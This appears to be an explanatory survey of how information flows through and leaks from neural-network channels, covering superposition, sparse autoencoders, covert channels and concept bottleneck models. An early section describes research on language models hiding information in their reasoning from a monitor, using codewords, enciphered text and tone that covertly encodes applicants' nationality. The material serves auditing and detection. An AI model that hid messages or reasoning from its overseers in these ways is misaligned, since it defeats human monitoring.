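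Usable information is also easier to measure. Xu and colleagues prove that it can be estimated accurately from samples if V is not too complex, with an error that is typically in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. The reader should be flexible enough to capture real relationships, but not so flexible that it finds false ones in small samples. If Y is a list of numbers and the reader can only use linear regression, with a fixed spread of errors, usable information is proportional to the fraction of variance explained (FVE). FVE is a common measure of reconstruction quality, equal to 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

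### Measuring the gap between two readers

An auditor can look for hidden content by comparing how much two readers gain from the same message. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to define steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another that looks innocent. Older definitions compare a message's statistics with those of innocent messages. Nobody has a reliable sample of innocent messages for the reasoning text that language models write while solving problems, because choosing one requires already knowing which texts hide something. Comparing statistics also fails to detect a hidden message that leaves them unchanged.

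The measure needs a receiver, which knows the code, and a Sentinel, a trusted reader of similar ability that doesn't. The auditor chooses a question with a known answer and a way of scoring responses, such as accuracy. Each reader answers with and without the message, and the auditor calculates

I_rec = receiver's score with the message − receiver's score without it

I_sen = Sentinel's score with the message − Sentinel's score without it

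gap = I_rec − I_sen

normalised gap = 1 − I_sen/I_rec

Each score should be the best that kind of reader can achieve. If the message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the Sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points and the normalised gap is 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the receiver's gain is inaccessible to the Sentinel. The auditor must be able to replay the message to both readers, and the message must affect their answers to the chosen question.

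Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on language models that they had trained to track a coin through a series of flips, with the same model acting as sender and receiver. One model wrote its reasoning using Sun or East for heads and Moon or West for tails. Reading this text raised its own accuracy by 52 points but that of a model without codewords by only about 4, a normalised gap of 0.92. A model that had learned only Sun and Moon gained 37 points, which reduced the gap to 0.29, although East and West were unfamiliar to it. The number of unfamiliar words did not predict the gap well, because text that used only Sun and Moon also contained two words unfamiliar to the model without codewords, yet the gap was 0.70.

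In a separate experiment with an openly readable code, a model summarised loan applications and then made decisions from its summaries. The model learned from biased training data to write negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones without mentioning nationality. The receiver and Sentinel both predicted the decision from the summary with about 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. The tone of the summaries still leaked information beyond the facts they reported, but the Sentinel could use that information as well as the receiver could.

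Neither reader could work out the applicant's nationality from the summary, although the sender had learned to vary its tone by nationality. Both gains were zero on this question, so the gap was zero too. An auditor needs to look at the two gains separately, because a zero gap can mean both readers understood the message or neither did.

The gap also depends on what the auditor is looking for. Rot13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, leaves digits unchanged. When Anwar and colleagues applied it to solutions of maths and multiple-choice problems, the gap for predicting the answer stayed near zero, but the gap for detecting remarks about being under evaluation rose steeply. An auditor who checked only the answers would have concluded that nothing was hidden in the texts.

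The choice of Sentinel matters just as much. A weaker Sentinel gave negative gaps on lightly enciphered text because it could solve fewer problems unaided and so gained more from the reasoning than the receiver did. A positive gap may mean only that the Sentinel is a less able reader, since the calculation does not take into account whether anyone meant to hide anything. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several Sentinels and treating a gap that persists with capable ones as stronger evidence. They estimate each reader's best score by prompting it, so a poor prompt for the Sentinel will make the gap look too large.

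Researchers can also use the gap to make messages more legible. Anwar and colleagues trained another model to rewrite the coin texts, rewarding it for reducing the gap and penalising it for changing the receiver's answers. It nearly eliminated the gap by making the information available to the Sentinel rather than removing it. This works for a known task with a chosen Sentinel, but it does not limit how much a text could hide from every available reader. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), still treats theoretical limits on what natural language can hide as an open problem.

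### Superposition

A message can be hard to read even when nothing in training rewards hiding its meaning. Suppose the sender can pass only one number, but the receiver needs two facts about a parcel, whether it contains glass and whether it has red tape. The sender could output 1 for glass, −1 for red tape and 0 for neither. If each feature occurs independently in one parcel in twenty, both occur together in only one in 400. In that case the two values cancel to 0 and the receiver misses both features. For the other 399 parcels, the single number conveys both facts correctly.

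Elhage and colleagues (2022) named this arrangement superposition and studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress a list of features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. With five features and a layer of two numbers, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, and gave each its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

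Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature at full strength also adds about 0.31 to the reading for each of its neighbours. The receiver can remove this interference by subtracting a constant and setting anything negative to zero. An auditor who looks at one dimension at a time will find it harder to tell which feature is active. If one feature points along the first dimension, the five features contribute 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 to it, so a value of 0.31 could mean either neighbour at full strength or the first feature at low strength. Wider layers can hold far more features than they have dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

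Later work found much the same pattern in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) described a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A feature also doesn't always correspond to a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that some models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions and can't be understood one direction at a time.

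### Sparse autoencoders

The usual remedy is to expand the vector again. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on recorded activation vectors, which turns each vector x into a much longer list f and then reconstructs x from it:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

A sparse autoencoder converts the message x into a longer list of entries fᵢ, then uses the list to compute a reconstruction x̂. A common version minimises |x − x̂|² + λ·Σfᵢ. The second term penalises large entries, so most end up at zero. The auditor can then look at the inputs that activate each entry and try to name it. Bricken and colleagues expanded a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, some of which responded to recognisable things such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. An auditor who reads one entry at a time can learn more about the input from the longer list than from x, even though the list contains no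 information about the input that was not in x.

Sparse autoencoders rely on only a few features being present at once. Most possible sets of directions would then explain the data badly, which helps to identify the right ones. If a channel's messages follow the same bell curve in every direction, like the reference distribution in the deep variational bottleneck, every rotation fits equally well, so the fit doesn't help to identify the right directions.

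Even where features are sparse, the reconstruction is incomplete. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model, and reported that they explained at least 65% of the variance. An auditor can't assume the unexplained remainder is unimportant, because the receiver may act on information carried by a small part of a vector's variance.

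A readable label can also be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) found features that seemed to represent a word's first letter but did not respond to some words with that letter, because more specific features responded instead. The set of features also depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that when only these weights changed, just 30% of the features in one large autoencoder recurred. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) found that classifiers trained on the features to detect particular properties had no consistent advantage over simpler methods applied to the original vectors. An auditor who knows what to look for may therefore do better to test for it directly. Sparse autoencoders remain useful for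 suggesting what to look for, provided the auditor checks the suggestions by experiment.

### What a limit on capacity guarantees

Even an auditor who can't read any of the messages can limit how much they convey. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The program might write to a file that the owner can read, or slow down the computer in a pattern that another program can detect. It might also encode data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see.

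Lampson observed that restricting the form of the bill could reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". A bill that must be a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024 carries at most 10 bits. If the secret is a random 40-bit number, the owner's chance of guessing it from one such bill is at most 2¹⁰/2⁴⁰, or about one in a billion. This limit holds for any code the program might use, so the customer doesn't need to understand the code or know whether there is one.

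The guarantee weakens as messages accumulate, so computer security specialists usually limit the rate at which a channel can carry information. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, traces the practice to criteria that became a US Department of Defense standard in 1985. These define a covert channel as one that lets a program transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which accompanies the criteria, classes rates above 100 bits per second as high because many computer terminals then ran at about that speed. It treats rates below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, and recommends that, where possible, administrators be able to audit any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. The limits are above zero because many slow channels are built deep into a system's design,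 and narrowing them further would also slow down legitimate users.

Whether such a limit is low enough depends on the size of the secret. At 1 bit per second, a program could send a yes-or-no answer in one second and a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes, but would need more than three months to send a megabyte. Similarly, a capacity limit in a neural network can prevent a receiver from getting a copy of the photograph, but can't prevent it from learning a fact small enough to fit in the message.

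The limit also covers only the channels that someone has counted. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. An auditor of a neural network has an advantage because the network's design lists every connection between its modules. Finding routes outside the network, such as files or memory that both modules can use, still requires the kind of search that Lampson described.

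## Measuring how many bits each input contributes

If one sender compresses a whole photograph into 3 bits, an auditor who knows the number of bits still doesn't know which parts of the photograph they describe. A designer can show this by splitting the input into parts and giving each part its own sender and narrow channel. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, used this arrangement to find which parts of an input matter for a prediction. They took the method from communications engineering, where it applies to problems such as several cameras each compressing footage for one central receiver without seeing what the others recorded.

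### One channel per input

Suppose the receiver must compute whether two bits differ. A single sender that receives both bits can compute the answer and send only that, so an auditor who reads the message learns nothing about how the answer depends on the input. If two senders receive one bit each, each has to send information about its own bit, and the receiver has to combine the two messages. The inputs therefore interact only after the channels, and the auditor can measure how much each one contributed.

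The training loss is the average over the examples of

−log q(y|t₁, …, t_N) + β·Σ KL[p(tᵢ|xᵢ) || r(tᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is one part of the input and tᵢ is the message about it. Each term in the sum is the penalty from the deep variational bottleneck. All the channels share one β, so a bit adds the same penalty whichever input it comes from, and training tends to allocate bits to the inputs where they improve the prediction most.

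Each sender writes a noisy message about its own input, as Alemi and colleagues' single sender did. The receiver, which can be any kind of network, predicts Y from all the messages together. Training adjusts the senders and the receiver together. It begins with β close to zero, so that the network can learn the task with almost unrestricted channels, and then raises β gradually until no message carries any information. The inputs that help least lose their bits first. Throughout the run, the experimenter records the prediction error and each channel's penalty. A single run covers the whole range from full information to none, and reading the record backwards shows which inputs gain bits first.

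The penalty only bounds the information from above, and Murphy and Bassett call it a "rather poor estimate". Murphy and Bassett (2023), in *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning*, measured the channels more precisely. They took K inputs at a time, drew a message for each, and averaged

log₂ [ p(tᵢ|xᵢ) / (1/K · Σⱼ p(tᵢ|xⱼ)) ]

Here i and j index the K inputs to one channel. The ratio divides a message's probability given its own input by its average probability over all K inputs. The average log of this ratio is a lower bound on the mutual information, and leaving the message's own input out of the denominator gives an upper bound. With K = 1,024, the two bounds were about 0.01 bits apart. The lower bound cannot exceed log₂ K, which is 10 bits here, so this precision depends on each channel carrying little information.

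The same calculation works for a single input value, so an auditor can use it to check rare values that the average penalty would hide.

### Reading a channel from a table

If an input has few possible values, the auditor can read its channel without interpreting the messages at all. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information*, take every pair of values, a and b, and calculate how much their message distributions overlap:

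BC(a,b) = ∫ √( p(t|a) · p(t|b) ) dt

The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures how much the distributions of messages for two input values overlap. At 1 the distributions are identical, so the receiver can't tell the two values apart, and at 0 it always can. If the messages are single numbers, normally distributed with standard deviation σ, two values whose means are 2σ apart have a coefficient of 0.61, which falls to 0.01 at 6σ. For the hour of the day, comparing every two values gives a 24-by-24 table with 276 different pairs.

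The table shows which inputs the sender distinguishes, and rotating or relabelling the messages doesn't change it. All 24 codes for the four kinds of object in the earlier worked example would produce the same table, so the auditor doesn't need to know which code the sender learned.

One bit of information can produce quite different tables. With four equally likely values, the sender might cleanly separate two from the other two, or make each value partly distinguishable from several others. In data on bicycle hire, the channel for the day of the week mainly separated weekends from weekdays, but most pairs of days fell between 0 and 1. Murphy and Bassett warn that such tables are easy to over-interpret, partly because people naturally think of a bit as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

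### A circuit, a painting and a glass

Murphy and Bassett first tested the method on a problem with a known answer. They generated a random circuit in which ten binary inputs pass through logic gates to produce one binary output, and trained the method only on examples of inputs and outputs. As β rose, the last input still contributing bits was the one that passed through the fewest gates. They then calculated how much information every possible subset of inputs gives about the output. Each subset the sweep selected was the most informative of its size. In the 2023 work, the sweep found a majority of the best subsets, a good result for one training run.

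Murphy and Bassett also trained networks to predict the colour at each position in the *Mona Lisa*. When the horizontal and vertical coordinates had separate channels, the picture broke down into increasingly coarse blocks, and the vertical channel was the last to lose its bits. Describing the same positions by their distances from four points gave a different series of approximations. The ranking of inputs therefore depends on how the designer divides the input, which they list as one of the method's limitations.

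The third system was a simulated glass made of large and small particles. Small regions of such a material suddenly rearrange when it deforms, and the task was to predict whether a given particle was about to set off a rearrangement. The inputs were 100 measurements of particle density in rings around the particle. Half the examples were positive.

| Glass | Accuracy with 1 bit | Accuracy with 20 bits |
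|---|---|---|
| Cooled gradually | 71.8% | 91.3% |
| Cooled rapidly | 69.5% | 85.4% |

With a little over 20 bits, the network roughly matched a standard classifier that used all 100 measurements at full precision. In the gradually cooled glass, the most useful single bit came mainly from two rings near the centre. Their tables showed that the receiver could partly distinguish densities on opposite sides of a cutoff, but not densities on the same side. In the rapidly cooled glass at 20 bits, the table for one ring showed several steps, which amounted to counting the particles in it.

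### Tables of everyday data

The inputs in the bicycle data can be understood without knowing physics. The task is to predict the number of rentals from 12 facts about the date, time and weather. With 2 bits in total, the network distinguished commuting times, the middle of the night and the rest of the day, and partly separated hot from cold. It used no information about the season or whether it was a working day. At 4 bits, it also distinguished working days from other days and the morning commute from the evening one. By 16 bits, it used nearly all the information about the hour and also distinguished winter from the other seasons.

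Four bits were enough to match the typical (root mean square) error of models that add up a separate effect for each input, about 100 rentals. With the channels open, the error fell to 38, close to the 36 of an unrestricted network. On other datasets, the method had the lowest error of the six compared at predicting wine quality, but came fifth on one of two sets of hospital records. Predicting deaths in intensive care from the other set and classifying mice from the levels of 77 proteins both required bits from many inputs at once, so an auditor would have to read many tables together.

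The tables also don't show how the receiver uses the information. Murphy and Bassett can tell that the network separates the two commutes, but not whether this distinction raises or lowers a particular forecast. Finding that out still requires a swapping test.

### Scoring image regions by adding noise

A related method works on networks that somebody has already trained. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, choose one layer of an image classifier and replace part of each activation r with noise:

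z = λ·r + (1 − λ)·ε

The noise ε has the mean and variance that the activation usually has, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original gets through. For each image, a short optimisation starts with every λ near 1 and adjusts the values to reduce the classification error plus β times the information passed, while the network's weights stay fixed. An activation one standard deviation from its mean counts as 0.64 bits at λ = 0.5 and 3.2 bits at λ = 0.9. Adding up the bits at each location gives a heatmap. In one picture, the faces of some monkeys scored up to 3 bits per pixel, and a tree scored almost nothing.

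These figures are upper bounds, so the network can give the correct answer without the regions that score zero. Schulz and colleagues point out that it may still use those regions without added noise. If an image shows the same kind of object twice, the method may discard some of the evidence as redundant.

A more serious problem appears in their accuracy figures. The classifier ResNet-50 was right on 76.0% of images without the noise and 98.4% with it at the recommended setting. They explain that the noise removes evidence against the correct class. But the optimisation is given the correct class, so where it puts the noise helps the network in a way that isn't normally available. The heatmap is therefore better evidence of which regions are enough to support a given answer than of how the network reached its own answer.

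Schulz and colleagues compared their method with older ones, which was mostly how researchers tested such methods at the time. They first checked how many of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. For ResNet-50 the figure was 62.0%, against 46.8% for the best older method and 16.7% for random scores. They also covered up parts of each image in order of their scores and measured how quickly the prediction failed. Their method came first or within 0.004 of first, with leading scores near 0.57. When they randomised the network's final layer, their method's heatmaps changed substantially, as they should, while those from two older methods stayed similar even with much of the network randomised.

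Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied the same idea to BERT, a language model, and scored each word or piece of a word. Deleting the top-scoring 11% from film reviews lowered the probability of the target label by 0.229, compared with 0.090 for the better of two established methods. On news articles, their method did slightly worse than both, at 0.029 against 0.033 and 0.036. They added the noise after the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, where the vector at each position also contains information from other words, so a position's high score may be due to information from elsewhere in the text.

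Later work found similar difficulties with images. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the image heatmaps are stretched from an inner layer's scores, so they only approximate the information in the pixels. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) argues that different values of β can produce entirely different explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes that an explanation is faithful only if the model was trained on the kind of altered input that the explanation uses. An explanation that relies on noise added only after training would fail this test. Murphy and Bassett add the noise throughout training, but the auditor then learns about a network built for the purpose.

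### Whether narrowness makes the channels legible

The channel for the hour of the day would be easy to read at any width because the designer gave its sender only that one input. Its messages can't directly describe anything else, and 24 values need at most 4.6 bits. Without the penalty, the table would tend to show every hour as distinct from every other, which reveals little about what matters to the prediction. The penalty removes the distinctions that the receiver can do without.

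Murphy and Bassett separated the two effects by training matched networks on a set of simple black-and-white images of varying complexity, with either one channel for the whole position or one for each coordinate. Both versions had the penalty. The separate channels revealed differences between the images that the single channel did not meaningfully show. The result was the same for the *Mona Lisa*, where a single sender computed the colour itself and tightening its channel only made the colours less accurate.

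A named channel can mislead if the inputs are related. In the bicycle data, the season's channel carried no bits at first, possibly because temperature already supplied much of the same information. When Murphy and Bassett described positions in the painting by six overlapping coordinates, the network eventually relied on two. A channel that carries no bits may therefore belong to a very important input that has a substitute requiring fewer bits. Named channels can also leak information about other inputs, since the receiver can infer something about the season from a few bits about temperature.

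### When the input is a whole image or text

The tables are impractical when one channel carries a whole image or text. A sample of 1,000 photographs has 499,500 pairs, and each entry shows only whether the receiver can tell two photographs apart. The auditor would still have to work out which difference between them matters, and the table would not cover photographs outside the sample. Measuring the channel also becomes harder, because the lower bound from 1,024 samples can't confirm more than 10 bits.

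Splitting the image into pixels restores the small tables but makes them nearly useless. A sender that receives only one pixel can't distinguish a wheel from a shadow, so the receiver has to do all the recognition, where the auditor can't inspect it. A compromise was possible for the glass. In one experiment, Murphy and Bassett gave all particles of the same size a shared channel, which carried each particle's position. Because a position has only two coordinates, they could map where bits were used on particles, and they found that distance from the centre mattered and direction hardly did.

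In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) instead put the bottlenecks inside an image classifier. The network, a small vision transformer, cuts each image into patches and processes them separately, except where its 36 attention heads pass information between them. Murphy gave every head a penalised channel, so patches could exchange information only through these channels until the network averaged them to classify the image. Accuracy on 100 kinds of object was 69.2% with no communication and 78.2% in the unmodified network. Compared with no communication, sending about 1.4 bits for every ten patches raised accuracy by one or two percentage points, and sending about 1.4 bits per patch added roughly two more. These channels show an auditor which heads transmit, to which patches, and how much. But the channels' inputs are vectors computed by the network, not named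 values that can be tabulated, so finding out what the heads transmit requires a separate study of each one.

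## Concept bottleneck models and the information that leaks through them

Unlike the few bits that attention heads exchange in Murphy's classifier, the signals in a concept bottleneck model have meanings that people choose before training. They list concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, and label the training images with them. The sender learns to predict the concepts from an image, and the receiver works out the answer from the predicted concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older design and showed that it could be nearly as accurate as ordinary networks.

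### The design

Koh and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models on two tasks. The first was grading the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays, using ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second was identifying 200 species of bird in the CUB collection of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes.

A person can inspect the predicted concepts and correct them. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that one value, and the receiver will compute a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing some wrong values with true ones, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network. A correction also works as a swapping test on one part of the message.

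They compared three ways of training the two modules. In independent training, the sender learns to predict the concepts while the receiver learns from the true concept labels, and the two are connected only afterwards. In sequential training, the sender learns first, and the receiver then learns from the sender's predictions, mistakes included. In joint training, both learn at once, by minimising

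task loss + λ·concept loss

A small λ gives the sender more freedom to depart from the concept labels if that helps the receiver.

| Training | Typical error in x-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the x-rays, using the concepts did not reduce accuracy. On the birds, joint training closed most of the gap with the ordinary network. The jointly trained sender got 3.1% of the bird attributes wrong, slightly fewer than the other two. Koh and colleagues proposed using this kind of concept accuracy to judge whether the values match their names, but it is a poor guide to what other information the values carry.

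### How a correct label can carry extra information

The sender usually passes soft concepts, which are numbers between 0 and 1, such as the estimated probability that each concept is present. Suppose half the images show cars, a quarter show birds and a quarter show aeroplanes, and the receiver has to classify them using a single concept, "wing present". The sender outputs 0.05 for cars, 0.91 for birds and 0.97 for aeroplanes. An auditor who counts anything above 0.5 as a yes will read both 0.91 and 0.97 as "wing present" and measure 100% concept accuracy. But the receiver can learn to distinguish aeroplanes from birds by checking whether the value is above 0.94.

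Call the true concept C, the value sent Ĉ and the answer Y. Identifying the object takes 1.5 bits. The true concept supplies 1 bit, because it separates cars from everything else, while the value sent supplies all 1.5. This is task leakage:

I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

Inter-concept leakage occurs when the value sent for one concept reveals more about another concept than the first concept's true label would. If the list also included "feathers present", which is true only of birds, the true wing label would give 0.31 bits of information about feathers, and the value sent for wings would give 0.81 bits.

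Leakage can cause a correction to a concept value to make the receiver's output wrong. Someone who is certain that the bird has a wing might raise the wing value from 0.91 to 1, and the receiver would then output "aeroplane".

Joint training rewards this code. The concept loss is −log₂ of the probability given to the correct label, which is 0.14 bits for the birds and 0.04 for the aeroplanes, or 0.09 on average. Telling the two apart saves the receiver 1 bit of task loss on each of these images, so the code lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 11. Even then, the sender could use 0.99 and 0.999, which still differ but add less than 0.01 bits to the concept loss, so raising λ shrinks the difference without removing it.

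### Leakage that nobody rewarded

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined models trained on the same x-ray and bird images. Maps of the pixels that influenced each concept prediction showed that a sender can predict a concept accurately while relying on parts of the image that don't show it. The paper attributed the extra information to joint training and suggested training the sender without reference to the task.

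Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that information can leak even when the sender is trained first and then frozen. They trained a sender on two concepts, whether a handwritten digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5, using images that included no 4s or 5s. The correct answer to both questions was always no, so the answers contained no information about which digit was shown. They then froze the sender and trained a receiver to tell odd digits from even ones using only the sender's two probabilities. The receiver was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

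Information leaks because a sender's confidence depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so even a confident no varies with the digit's shape. Mahinpei and colleagues found a correlation of −0.72 between the value for "4" and an image's position along the main direction of variation among the images. A classifier given only that position told odd from even 86% of the time.

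In another experiment, each example had three independent hidden numbers, and the task was to decide whether at least two were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of the numbers. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a random example whose correct answer is yes gets a higher score than a random one whose correct answer is no, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The true values of the two known concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, and its predicted value for either known concept predicted the missing one with an AUC of about 0.75.

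Mahinpei and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, and both failed. First, they added an unlabelled value to the message to capture the missing concept, but it did not do so consistently and sometimes also carried information about the labelled concepts. Second, they tried concept whitening, an earlier method that removes correlations between concepts during training. They could still predict each concept from the others' representations, because uncorrelated quantities can still share a great deal of information. They warn that even if a model's "tremor" value predicts Parkinson's disease, for example, tremor itself may not predict it in the data.

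### Measuring what leaks

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the definitions of leakage into scores. Their score for task leakage through concept i is

max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y))

The first score for the wing concept is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. A second score compares the mutual information between each pair of sent values to the mutual information between the corresponding true labels.

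Parisini and colleagues looked for pairs of models that were indistinguishable on ordinary tests. In one pair, trained on simulated 3D shapes, both models had an accuracy of 1.000, to three decimal places, on both concepts and answers. The researchers then replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones. One model did as well as a receiver trained on true concepts, and the other fell 67 percentage points short. Both leakage scores were higher for the model that fell short.

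Across eight datasets, the correlation between the task leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49, on photographs of skin lesions, to 0.84. A correlation of 0.49 means that the score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall between models. The task leakage score correlated more strongly with the shortfall than an older measure, the oracle impurity score, on all eight datasets, while inter-concept leakage did so on only five. Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is imperfect, because a model can respond well to corrections and still leak.

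They used the scores to look for causes of leakage. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a receiver whose form was too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. Raising λ reduced leakage, but only down to a minimum above zero. This minimum was higher when the sender passed log-odds, which are unbounded, than when it passed probabilities.

Concept embedding models, which send a whole vector for each concept, leaked the most. Raising λ made each vector a better predictor of its intended concept, but also of the other concepts. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier result in which such models identified birds about as well with up to 90% of their concepts removed, so the named concepts can't have been the main source of that accuracy.

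A score for each concept separately can miss a fact that two values convey only in combination, like the pair of bits that indicates a fragile parcel when they differ. Subtracting one quantity from another can also hide leakage, since a value that is wrong about its own concept loses some information about Y and may gain as much from elsewhere. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid both problems by considering all the concepts together and asking what the message adds once the true concepts are known:

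I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

They estimate the two terms by training one classifier to predict Y from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the message. The result therefore measures the information that this kind of classifier can use. In tests on artificial data with 30 levels of built-in leakage, estimates from XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, fell fairly steadily as the leakage was reduced. Random forests, which also combine trees, often gave negative estimates, even though the true quantity cannot be negative.

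They used only artificial data, and in most of the tests they also constructed the messages themselves. They did run a preliminary experiment with a trained concept bottleneck model, in which leakage fell as λ rose, as expected. Both groups' measures need true concept labels, so an auditor can't apply them to the messages a model produces in everyday use without labelling some of those messages.

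### A penalty on each concept

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows directly from the training objective. Koh and colleagues' method gives a layer one neuron per concept and trains each neuron to predict its concept, but the objective does not penalise a neuron for carrying other information. Having few dimensions does not limit how many bits the layer can carry, since one value could in principle encode the entire image and still predict its concept perfectly. In information bottleneck terms, the message is sufficient for the concept but not minimal.

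Their remedy adds a penalty for the information that each value z carries about the image x beyond its concept c:

task loss + β·concept loss + γ·Σ KL[p(zⱼ|xⱼ) || q(zⱼ|cⱼ)]

Here j numbers the concepts, and every xⱼ is the same image x. The conditional entropy bottleneck uses the same kind of penalty, with the label in place of the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the sender adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty becomes the squared distance between the value before noise and a fixed target, which is 3 for yes and −3 for no.

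Suppose the sender in the wing example passed log-odds. Its values of 0.91 and 0.97 would become 2.3 and 3.5, and with the noise added, a receiver could tell birds from aeroplanes only about 72% of the time. The penalty also pulls both values towards 3, and they would be identical if they reached it.

Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage using attributes that they had left off the concept list. For each one, they estimated how much of the uncertainty about it the message removed, beyond what the true concepts did. These are the averages for attributes relevant to the task, with and without a strong penalty:

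| Dataset | Leakage without | Leakage with | Task accuracy without | Task accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simulated shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, the task was to identify an object's shape from concepts that carried little information about it. The ordinary concept bottleneck model identified the shape almost perfectly, which means that most of its success came from leakage. Its messages also retained information irrelevant to the task, removing 7.4% of the uncertainty about one irrelevant attribute in MPI3D and 20.6% in Shapes3D. The penalty eliminated this irrelevant information at every strength tested.

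The results on photographs are much weaker. The strong penalty removed about a twentieth of the measured leakage on CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues concede that removing all of it remains difficult for such varied images. Concept accuracy fell by no more than half a percentage point on any of the three photographic datasets, so the penalty did little harm to the information it was meant to preserve.

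Their Shapes3D results also show how a leakage measure can mislead. With a weak penalty, measured leakage was only 2.5%, yet the model identified every shape. The measure covered the colours of the floor and walls, while the receiver needed information about the shape itself. An auditor who tested only for those colours would have thought the channel leaked very little.

The penalty made corrections more reliable, at least where there was leakage to remove. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, correcting many concepts in an ordinary concept bottleneck model could increase its errors. Models with a weak or medium penalty improved the most when people corrected only some of the concepts. On AwA2, where all the models leaked little, the penalty made almost no difference. The penalty also determines what value a correction should insert, because it sets a target of 3 for a yes, whereas Koh and colleagues had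 to choose a typical high value from those the sender had produced.

### Yes-or-no concepts and permitted side routes

A simpler remedy is to use hard concepts, which are rounded to yes or no before the receiver gets them. Rounding removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.97 by turning both into 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts had no bearing on the answer. Models with soft (unrounded) concepts still classified accurately, while those with hard concepts fell to about 50%, the accuracy expected when the concepts are irrelevant.

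Each hard concept carries at most one bit, but a long list can carry far more than the task requires. The 112 bird attributes can carry up to 112 bits, while identifying one of 200 species takes only about 7.6. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts, defined by random boundaries between images, captured more about the data than the researchers had expected. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) cites this finding as a reason to redesign hard models too.

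Parisini and colleagues, by contrast, treat hard models as free of leakage by definition. The disagreement is partly about training, since their hard models are also trained independently. A sender that mistakes one airline's striped tails for feathers reveals the airline, even with hard concepts. A receiver trained on the sender's predictions could learn to use this mistake, but one trained only on true labels cannot. The message contains the information either way, so an auditor concerned with what it could reveal to another reader would still count this as leakage.

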